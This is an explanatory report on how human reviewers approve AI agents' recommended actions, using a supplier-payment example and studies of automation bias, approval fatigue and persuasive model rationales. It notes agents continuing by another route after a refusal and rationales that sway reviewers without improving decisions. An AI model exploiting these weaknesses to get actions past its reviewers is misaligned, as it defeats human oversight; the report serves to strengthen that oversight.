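# Human approval of actions recommended by AI: how reviewers are swayed and how to limit the harm

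## What an approval step does and the ways it fails

An approval step holds an action recommended by an AI system until a person, the reviewer, allows or refuses it. Organisations require approval for payments and, in software work, for shell commands, which are typed instructions that make a computer copy or delete files or run programs. Approval steps rely on reviewers to refuse wrong recommendations. Research on whether people do this well began decades before language models, in process plants and cockpits.

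### The parts in order

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. Suppose a company's agent, which has access to the invoice archive and the payment system, recommends 1,000 supplier payments a month, averaging $2,000 each, or about $2 million in total. A clerk approves each payment. The company caps single payments at $5,000 and the monthly total at $2.2 million.

The agent reads an invoice, compares it with the order and recommends payment. The clerk sees the recommendation alongside a rationale, which is the model's own explanation for it. The rationale might say that the amount matches the order and that the supplier changed banks in March. The clerk may not have the records to check these claims. Some systems also let the reviewer question the model in a chat.

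The clerk then decides. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the controls on current agents and identifies runtime approval as the only one that pauses the agent until a person decides. Depending on the product, the trigger may be a command that matches a list of dangerous patterns, a rule the user wrote, or an attempt to reach outside a sandbox, the enclosed area in which the agent may act freely. The simplest products give the reviewer two buttons, allow and deny, while others accept comments or changes to the plan.

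Few organisations want a person to review every recommended action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules pass low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. The payment company has no allow rules, so all 1,000 recommendations reach the clerk, about 50 each working day.

Refusing an action blocks that action, but the agent may still pursue the same goal another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

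After approval, the system must execute the same action the reviewer saw, so *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends binding each review to the exact action. If the agent can change the account number after the clerk clicks, the clerk has not approved the payment that is made. The paper also notes that several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one, which careful review of single actions can miss. For example, three payments of $4,000 against one $12,000 order each fall under the company's limit, so a clerk who looks at them one at a time has no reason to object.

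A cap is a limit, authorised in advance, on what may be done. It can apply to each action (the $5,000), to a running total (the $2.2 million) or to a rate, such as a maximum number of payments per day. A cap limits the damage but does not identify the wrong payments, so $1,900 sent to a fraudster's account passes both of the company's limits. If a cap relies only on the clerk's attention or a line in the agent's instructions, a $6,000 payment can still go through. Independent enforcement means that a system checks the action itself, and neither the model nor the reviewer can override that system in normal operation. Here, that would be payment software that rejects the $6,000 payment even if the clerk has approved it.

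### Scoring the reviewer

A recommendation is wrong, for this purpose, if the company would refuse it knowing all the facts: the invoice is a duplicate, the amount is inflated, the bank account belongs to someone else. Suppose that 20 of the month's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The 2% is an assumption to make the arithmetic concrete. Every decision then falls into one of four cells, which for one fairly good clerk might look like this:

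| | Clerk refuses | Clerk approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | 15 (caught) | 5 (wrong approvals) | 20 |
| Recommendation is right | 10 (false refusals) | 970 (right approvals) | 980 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer refuses, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false refusal rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer refuses, here 10 of 980, or about 1%.

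The approval rate, which is the figure most systems log, is 97.5%. A second clerk who refused 25 payments picked at random would have exactly the same approval rate and would catch, on average, half of one wrong payment. A third who approved everything without reading would make the right decision 98% of the time. In general, if *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false refusal rate, then

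approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

When 2% of payments are wrong (*p* = 0.02), a reviewer who catches every wrong payment has an approval rate only two percentage points lower than one who catches none, and a modest difference in false refusals can hide that gap. So when most recommendations are right, you can't tell from a high approval rate alone whether reviewers are catching errors. The rate is also a poor guide to why they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

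The catch rate is harder to measure because nobody knows which of the 975 approved payments were wrong. One way to measure it is for the organisation to place recommendations it knows are wrong, called seeded errors, in the queue.

Catch rate and false refusal rate have to be read together. A clerk who turns suspicious and refuses more of everything will catch more wrong payments without having become any better at spotting them. Discrimination is how well a reviewer tells right recommendations from wrong ones, apart from a general readiness to approve. The tools for separating the two come from signal detection theory, which *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* applies to people working with automated aids. Its usual measure is

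*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false refusal rate),

where *z* turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The clerk in the table scores about 3.0, and the one who refuses at random scores zero. On the theory's standard assumptions, the first clerk could raise the catch rate to 90% through suspicion alone, with *d′* unchanged, but would then refuse about 43 right payments a month instead of 10.

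### What control rooms and cockpits had already shown

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process control, that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, because the person cannot verify its decisions as they come and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

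Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she also wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. She added that operators who no longer do the work lose the knowledge they would need to notice a fault. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour limit does not carry over directly to a clerk, who has a new decision to make every few minutes. The loss of knowledge carries over better, because a clerk who has stopped preparing payments will gradually lose track of what each supplier normally charges.

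In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with colleagues, had pilots fly simulated scenarios that offered chances for two kinds of mistake. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. An error of commission is following a wrong automated directive without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. Approving a wrong payment is an error of commission. Their paper, *Automation Bias*, attributed both kinds of error to using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

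The cleanest early evidence comes from an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. In it, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, tracking a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Since the groups differed only in whether they had the aid, ordinary inattention cannot explain the gap.

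The aid also gave six wrong directives, each of which the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. This second result is weaker evidence than the first. People without an aid have no wrong directives to follow, so the experiment had no comparison group for errors of commission. The joystick task also competed for the students' attention throughout, so the result doesn't predict how often a clerk whose only task is review would follow wrong directives.

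Over all 100 events, though, the group with the aid gave more correct responses (88.67) than the group without it (83.68). An aid can improve the total while causing errors that nobody would have made without it, and those errors are the ones that matter for an approval step.

A follow-up study of 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, tested several remedies. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. Adding a second crew member or putting the word "Verify" on every directive made no difference, and telling people that they must check brought no reliable improvement. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand did help, but people given that explanation still followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training.

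People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. It often follows a visible mistake, because people tend to forgive algorithms less readily than they forgive each other. The findings are mixed, and in some experiments people preferred the algorithm's advice. In the payment company, aversion would appear as a jump in false refusals after one embarrassing payment. The catch rate might also rise, and a manager who looked only at that rate would conclude that the clerk had improved.

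### Four causes of a wrong approval

When a clerk approves a payment to a fraudster, at least four things may have gone wrong, and people often call all of them over-reliance.

The first is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. Skitka's research distinguished failing to look at the other evidence from looking at it but giving it too little weight. A log of which documents the clerk opened would help show which had happened. The bias persists with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort matters for approval steps because approving usually takes one click, while refusing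 means writing a reason and chasing a supplier.

Persuasion is a change in the reviewer's decision caused by the model's argument for a recommendation rather than by the recommendation itself. For example, the clerk notices that the bank account is new, reads in the model's explanation that the supplier changed banks in March, and approves the payment. Without that explanation, the clerk would have phoned the supplier.

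Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a reviewer handles more requests. At the extreme, the reviewer stops reviewing requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working on files and counts 80 in which actions were approved automatically. Some users had accepted the risk of switching prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

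Finally, the reviewer may lack the information or skill needed to judge. The same paper counts 31 reports in which the approval prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell what that code does, however alert or sceptical they are. In the payment company, the reviewer might be a clerk whose screen doesn't show the bank account, or one too new to know that this supplier never bills twice in a month.

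A single wrong approval rarely reveals its cause. Comparisons across many decisions can, if the company gives matched sets of seeded errors to comparable clerks and varies one thing at a time:

| Cause | What to vary | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Documents alone, or the same documents with a bare "pay" recommendation | Catch rate falls when the recommendation appears |
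| Persuasion | Bare recommendation, or the same recommendation with a rationale or chat | Catch rate falls further when the model argues |
| Approval fatigue | Position in the queue, or the number of requests that day | Catch rate falls late in the queue or on heavy days |
| Lack of information or skill | Missing document supplied, or an experienced reviewer put in, with no recommendation and ample time | Catch rate starts low and rises with the document or the expert |

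Each set should also include right payments, so that a change in how well clerks tell right payments from wrong ones is not mistaken for a change in how readily they approve payments in general, or the reverse. It makes sense to run the last comparison first. If a rested clerk working without a recommendation cannot spot the wrong payments, the other three tests will show no problem, but only because the catch rate was already too low to fall.

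The causes also contribute to one another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, so what looks like fatigue may have begun as a lack of information. Alberdi (2009), reviewing the automation-bias literature with examples from health care, objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the user is at fault, which leads organisations to turn to training or new procedures that do not address every cause. Training will not help, for example, when a clerk's screen leaves out the account number.

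## Estimating how many wrong actions a reviewer will approve

The 75% catch rate for the payment company's clerk (15 of 20 wrong payments) was an assumption. Researchers have measured catch rates from about 5% to about 80% by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many of them people rejected. The tasks ranged from clicking through command prompts to comparing a number with a table or reading a mammogram. The main experiments did not vary how strongly the AI argued for its recommendation, so their results are a baseline, before any added effect of persuasion.

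### Approving commands one click at a time

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each shell command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial of how people answer these prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the trial and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

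Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain that decline, but so could a growing expectation that the prompts are harmless. The testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic's article does not explain how the study chose when to swap in a dangerous command.

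The article gives no false refusal rate for the testers, so their discrimination can only be estimated roughly, using Anthropic's product data. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts, and if nearly all of those prompts are safe, their false refusal rate is close to 3%. Applying that rate to the testers gives a *d′* of about 0.8 for the whole trial and about 0.2 after 50 prompts, compared with 3.0 for the payment clerk. The exact values are unreliable because the estimate combines data from paid testers and ordinary users, but it suggests that late in a session the testers refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse commands of any kind.

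Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which are frequent requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users may reject a plan simply because they don't want it, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch wrong plans. Still, it shows that they don't approve everything the agent proposes.

Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. A reviewer can catch only the actions that reach the approval step. If a quarter of dangerous commands arose in sessions without prompts, and reviewers caught 13.6% of the rest, people would stop only about 10% of the total.

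The 13.6% may not carry over unchanged to other settings. Anthropic paid for the trial and published it in an article explaining why it was making the automated checker the default, so a low human score supported its argument. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully, although one who is hurrying to finish might not. The trial also measured habit rather than persuasion, because it did not compare prompts that argued for the command with prompts that didn't.

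### Checking when the evidence is available

Reviewers do better when they have more information than a command alone, but how much better depends on the type of error. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, separates errors by type. Participants saw tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to judge whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Each participant checked ten tables, of which the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven had wrong figures.

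Participants caught 82% of the figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits. They caught about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, such as last year's emissions instead of this year's. They caught only 31% of those that were in the table but broke a rule for what counts as emissions, even though the rules were printed at the bottom of the screen. In the payment company, an amount that differs from the order resembles a digit slip, and a correctly priced invoice for work that the contract doesn't cover resembles a broken rule.

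Lack of knowledge also caused errors in the other direction. One table came with a correct figure that only someone familiar with emissions accounting could confirm, and just 21% of participants gave the right answer.

The researchers required half the participants to type in the right value whenever they flagged a figure. This extra effort led them to accept more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other half, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for other factors. So the extra work seems to have made people readier to approve figures without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. That would still leave an organisation worse off if it loses far more from a wrong approval than from a wrong refusal.

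Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but this made no clear difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptical participants were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. However, scepticism may not have caused the better results, because the researchers did not assign these attitudes and fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey.

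Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on a wrong figure and 55 on a right one. An organisation that logged only the time per request could not have told which errors were getting through.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. It was also short and used online crowdworkers, which limits what its results can predict about a clerk who reviews 50 payments a day.

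Comparing responses to the same recommendation when it is attributed to an AI or to a person gets closer to the effect of the AI itself. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to revise the grade on one student exercise. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and half read that an AI had. The recommended grade was always 5 out of 10, which was too harsh for the teachers whose exercise deserved 8 and too lenient for those whose exercise deserved 2. A list showed whether each of the student's five answers was correct, so anyone could work out the right grade by counting.

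The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's grade and the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points:

| Recommended grade | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap for harsh grades by 0.30 points, or 22%. The label made no detectable difference for lenient grades, but that estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a 0.63-point reduction to a 0.41-point increase.

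The size of the gaps in every cell matters more here than the label. Even when teachers had the answer in front of them and believed a colleague had given the grade, the average gap was at least about half the original error. So most of the problem was not specific to AI. People tend to stay near a number someone has already given them, and the AI label added to that tendency in one of the two cases. A company that replaced its AI's recommendations with a junior employee's would probably still see many wrong approvals.

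Reviewers who can't look up the correct answer may be no better at catching large errors than small ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people without access to the correct answers monitored an algorithm's predictions of how well others had performed. They adjusted 60% of the predictions with the largest errors, which were at least 26 percentile points off, and 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust, they corrected the large errors by less. A clerk with the order on the screen, however, should find a $4,000 overcharge easier to spot than a $40 one.

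Some evidence exists only if the reviewer produces it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a coding agent and could run its code on their own inputs. The code was sound, visibly failed the supplied checks, or had a "silent" defect, meaning that it passed those checks but broke a less obvious requirement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They missed silent defects but felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose the fault. A clerk who sees that an invoice matches the order may feel equally confident, but the match doesn't show who owns the bank account.

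### What professionals catch

Expertise in the task helps, but doctors still follow a good deal of wrong advice. The closest trial with a language model, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

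Physicians given error-free ChatGPT recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. If those errors did not affect the other three cases, the second group was right in roughly 62% of the cases where ChatGPT was wrong. This approximates the catch rate but probably overstates it, because a physician who never opened the recommendation counts as having resisted it. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may be because good advice helped the first group rather than because bad advice harmed the second.

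Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and the readings were not part of patient care, so the figures may differ in a hospital, but the comparison between levels of experience is still informative.

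*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total, and most had similar results. In one, 30 physicians read heart traces with an automated diagnosis that was wrong half the time. Wrong diagnoses cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from about 85% to 42% and that of other physicians from about 86% to 27%. Across the studies, experience with the specific task protected people most consistently, while confidence alone did not consistently protect them. In one study, people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more often than those who knew very little or a lot. Similarly, in the grading experiment, the AI label mainly affected younger and more technologically confident teachers, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

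The review does not establish how common automation bias is, because it covers studies selected for their focus on automation bias or over-reliance. Three of the 35 still did not find it. In one of these, on decisions about teachers' contracts, participants followed the algorithm mainly when its advice matched their stereotypes. Such a reviewer would catch some wrong recommendations and reliably approve others, and the average catch rate would not show the difference.

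There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and found no detectable difference. This is evidence that the doctors were not copying its output wholesale. But the comparison used no planted errors, so it does not measure how often doctors catch them.

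### When wrong recommendations are rare

More than half of the scored figures in the emissions experiment were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study. Only 2% of the payment company's recommendations are wrong, and that alone is good reason to expect a lower catch rate.

People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) described the effect, and later research found it among newly trained airport screeners. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in advance. When it was 10%, they missed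 51.1% of the cancerous cells, a higher rate than when half the cells were cancerous, but they raised false alarms less often.

Signal detection theory explains why this can happen to someone whose eyesight and attention have not changed. Much of the evidence is ambiguous, and if nearly all payments are right, an odd-looking payment is probably right too. Suppose that the evidence in front of the clerk is *L* times as likely to appear with a wrong payment as with a right one. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the clerk should refuse when

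*L* > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false refusal / cost of a wrong approval],

where *p* is again the share of recommendations that are wrong. If the clerk treats both mistakes as equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half the payments are wrong and 49 when 2% are. For a clerk with a *d′* of 3.0, that change lowers the catch rate from 93% to 58% with no loss of discrimination.

But a wrong approval is worse for the company than a false refusal. If a wrong approval costs $2,000 and a false refusal costs $20 of staff time, the threshold falls to about 0.5. The same clerk would then catch 96% of wrong payments and refuse about 100 correct ones a month. Few clerks will lower their threshold this far unprompted, because they hear complaints about every false refusal and may never learn of a wrong approval.

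Researchers have shown the prevalence effect for X-rays and cell images, but the evidence for the review of AI recommendations is indirect. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research showing that people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, although by less than the added reliability would justify. More dependence should mean a lower catch rate, but that is an inference. Anthropic's trial fits the pattern, with only one dangerous command per session, but it never varied the number. Beck and colleagues found contrary evidence when they made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, which had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's expectations, so it is sensible to assume that rarity lowers the catch rate by an unknown amount.

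### Choosing a starting catch rate

An organisation that has not yet tested its own reviewers can start from the study that most resembles its approval step:

| Task | Share of recommendations that were wrong | Wrong recommendations caught, or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving commands after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | One per session | About 5% |
| Approving commands, all sessions (Anthropic) | One per session | 13.6% |
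| Rating mammograms, inexperienced and very experienced readers (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 12 of 40 | 20% and 46% |
| Checking a figure against a written rule (Beck and colleagues) | 4 of 7 | 31% |
| Diagnosing cases with optional ChatGPT advice (trial in Pakistan) | 3 of 6 | Roughly 62% |
| Checking a figure against a table (Beck and colleagues) | 4 of 7 | 77% to 82% |

For frequent one-click approvals, a reasonable starting estimate is that reviewers catch 14% of wrong actions, or 5% if they face dozens of requests in a session. For slower review, it helps to group the likely errors by what a reviewer would need to do to notice them. Suppose that of the company's 20 wrong payments, eight don't match the order on the screen, eight break a rule in the contract, and four go to a changed bank account that the screen doesn't show. At the rates from the emissions experiment, the clerk would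 catch about 77% of the first group and 31% of the second, but couldn't catch any of the last four. In total, the clerk would catch eight or nine of the 20 payments, or about 43%.

The 43% is better treated as an upper estimate, because wrong payments are much rarer here than in the experiment and the clerk's queue is much longer. No study gives the right size for that correction. The company could take Anthropic's 14% as a lower estimate and work out the consequences of both. If *N* is the number of recommendations, the expected number of wrong approvals is

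*Np*(1 − *c*),

with *c* as the catch rate. For 1,000 payments a month this comes to between 11 and 17 wrong approvals, or roughly $23,000 to $35,000 if wrong payments are of average size. The share of wrong recommendations is just as uncertain as the catch rate. If it is 4% instead of 2%, both figures double.

An average can also mislead when errors share a cause. If the 20 wrong payments are unrelated and the clerk has an even chance of catching each one, about ten will get through, and almost never all 20. If they are all invoices from one fraudster who has learned to imitate a regular supplier, the clerk may well approve every one. The estimate should therefore cover errors with a shared cause separately.

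The company should replace these borrowed figures with its own measurements as soon as it has them, and even a small test helps. If clerks caught 13 of 30 seeded errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate on errors of that kind would run from about 27% to 61%.

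## Judging whether the model's written reasons sway the reviewer

Most of the experiments behind these catch rates did not compare a recommendation alone with the same recommendation plus a rationale, so they cannot separate persuasion by the rationale from automation bias. Experiments that made this comparison mostly found that a rationale leads people to follow the model somewhat more often without improving their decisions. Rationales helped a great deal in the main exception, a task in which readers could check the model's reasoning against a text in front of them.

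A rationale may not be an account of how the model reached its recommendation, though it looks like one. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model produces its reasons by the same process of text prediction as the recommendation, so the reasons are a plausible story that fits the recommendation. If the payment agent writes that the amount matches the order, the clerk learns what to check but can't be sure that the agent checked it.

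### Screening proposals with and without a rationale

Lane and colleagues ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. In 3,002 decisions, 228 evaluators judged whether 48 real entries to a health equity competition met the minimum standard for the next round. The researchers randomly varied what the evaluators saw. Some saw only the entry, some also saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a rationale.

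The researchers have revised their paper since 2024 and changed its emphasis. The later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the model. Ethical Psychology (2025), a blog that reprinted an abstract under the same title, gives the figure as 19 percentage points. The figure compares evaluators with and without AI help, so it does not measure the effect of the rationale. Two secondary accounts appear to describe a newer version: Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) and *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the digital agency Okoone.

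| Version | Effect of AI help compared with none | Effect of adding a rationale | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Evaluators rejected entries 9 points more often | They followed the model 12 points more often on matters of judgement, with no clear difference on matters of fact | Not the focus |
| 2025 | Evaluators agreed with the model 19 points more often | They complied more | Both AI groups beat the group without AI; the rationale brought no further gain |
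| 2026, according to Wright and Okoone | Agreement was about 75%, against 54% without AI | They accepted more recommended rejections, including wrong ones | The bare recommendation improved decisions; the recommendation with a rationale did not |

Evaluators without AI matched GPT-4's recommendations 54% of the time without seeing them. Among evaluators who saw them, agreement was roughly 75% with or without a rationale. So the recommendation itself produced most of the change, and that part is not persuasion in the sense used here. Automation bias doesn't explain all of that part either, because people who saw only the recommendation made better decisions than people without AI, so some of the extra agreement was with good advice.

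The rationale had a narrower effect, mainly when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry. In the 2024 analysis, it made no clear difference when the grounds for rejection were factual, but when they were a matter of opinion, evaluators went along with the model 12 points more often. At the payment company, a well-written rationale would probably sway the clerk more on whether a repair counts as "maintenance" under the contract, which is a judgement, than on whether an amount matches the order, which is a fact.

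In this experiment the damaging mistake was rejecting a good entry, whereas at an approval step it is approving a bad payment. Both happen when a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, but people may be easier to sway in one direction than the other. According to Okoone, the researchers link their result to negativity bias, the tendency to give negative information more weight than positive information. Rejecting something also feels easier to justify when the evidence is unclear. An agent's argument for blocking a supplier may therefore sway a clerk more than its argument for paying one.

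"Wrong" is also less clear-cut here than it is for a payment to a fraudster. Four experts supplied the benchmark, so a wrong rejection is one they disagreed with. Both the 2025 and 2026 versions report that the rationale did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did. They are less consistent about whether it did harm, since in the 2025 version evaluators with a rationale still did better than evaluators without AI.

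The rationale affected experts and other evaluators alike. This seems to conflict with the evidence that experience with a task protects people, but Lane and colleagues classed 72 evaluators as experts because they were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, which is a loose measure of skill at screening. The researchers also tracked mouse clicks and found that evaluators who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. The rationale may have given them something to check, or people who already disagreed may have gone looking for support, and the click data don't show which.

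GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer wrong recommendations and write better prose to support their recommendations. This experiment can't show which change would matter more.

### Testing whether stronger rhetoric matters

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) directly varied the model's written explanations. They recruited 320 people online and showed them short tables of facts about individuals. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and half predicted whether a person earned more than a set amount. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, gave a prediction for each case and was right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time.

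A quarter of the participants saw only the model's prediction. The others also saw a rationale, which the researchers had prompted the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Rationales in the three styles were similar in length and reading difficulty, so neither factor is likely to explain the results. Each person made 20 decisions.

Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive rationales would increase reliance on the model and reduce accuracy, but the results did not fit this prediction. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral rationale than when they saw the prediction alone. The increase with the persuasive rationale was not statistically significant, and the extremely persuasive rationale had even less effect.

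A neutral paragraph was enough to make people follow the model more often, so a company that only told its agent to avoid persuasive wording would probably still have most of the problem.

Wording may still matter. With 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between neutral and persuasive rationales. The most extreme rationales contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off, and more skillful, restrained ones might have been more persuasive. In the 2025 version of the screening experiment, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed with the model more when its narrative was more persuasive and more consistent across criteria. But that experiment had only one rationale condition, so the researchers did not assign persuasiveness at random. The entries that drew the most convincing criticism may have had the most flaws.

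Marusich and colleagues then checked whether the extra reliance was on right or wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. With a rationale, people followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. This is the paper's most worrying result, but it comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not committed to in advance, and such findings are more likely to be flukes.

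Other exploratory results point the same way, though weakly. About 30% of participants in both the prediction-only and neutral groups were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups, but chance could explain that difference. People also took much longer to decide after reading an extremely persuasive rationale, even though timing started only once the whole text had appeared. They were no more accurate, so slow decisions were not proof of careful review.

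Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to a payment clerk. Participants learned the right answer after every decision, while a clerk may never hear about a wrong approval. If that feedback limited their trust in the model, the effect on a clerk would be larger. Participants also couldn't confirm a prediction before deciding, because a student's study hours and absences can only suggest whether the student will pass. A rationale could therefore give them little to verify, whereas a clerk with the order on the screen can check the rationale against it.

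### How steady accuracy can hide more wrong approvals

A finding of "no change in accuracy" can hide a change that matters a great deal to an approval step. Suppose a model makes 400 recommendations and 75% of them are right. When reviewers see only the recommendations, they follow 85% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. When they also see rationales, they follow 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

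| | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 300) | 255 | 270 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 100) | 50 | 60 |
| Correct decisions (of 400) | 305 | 310 |
| Accuracy | 76.25% | 77.5% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 40% |

Accuracy has gone up slightly, while the share of wrong recommendations that people approve has risen by ten points. Accuracy counts every decision equally and most of the recommendations are right, so a small gain on the right ones outweighs a larger loss on the wrong ones. If a rationale raises the share of right recommendations followed by *a*, and the share of wrong ones followed by *b*, then

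change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

where *p* is again the share of recommendations that are wrong. When *p* is 25%, *b* can be three times as large as *a* before accuracy begins to fall. When *p* is 2%, as in the payment company, it can be 49 times as large.

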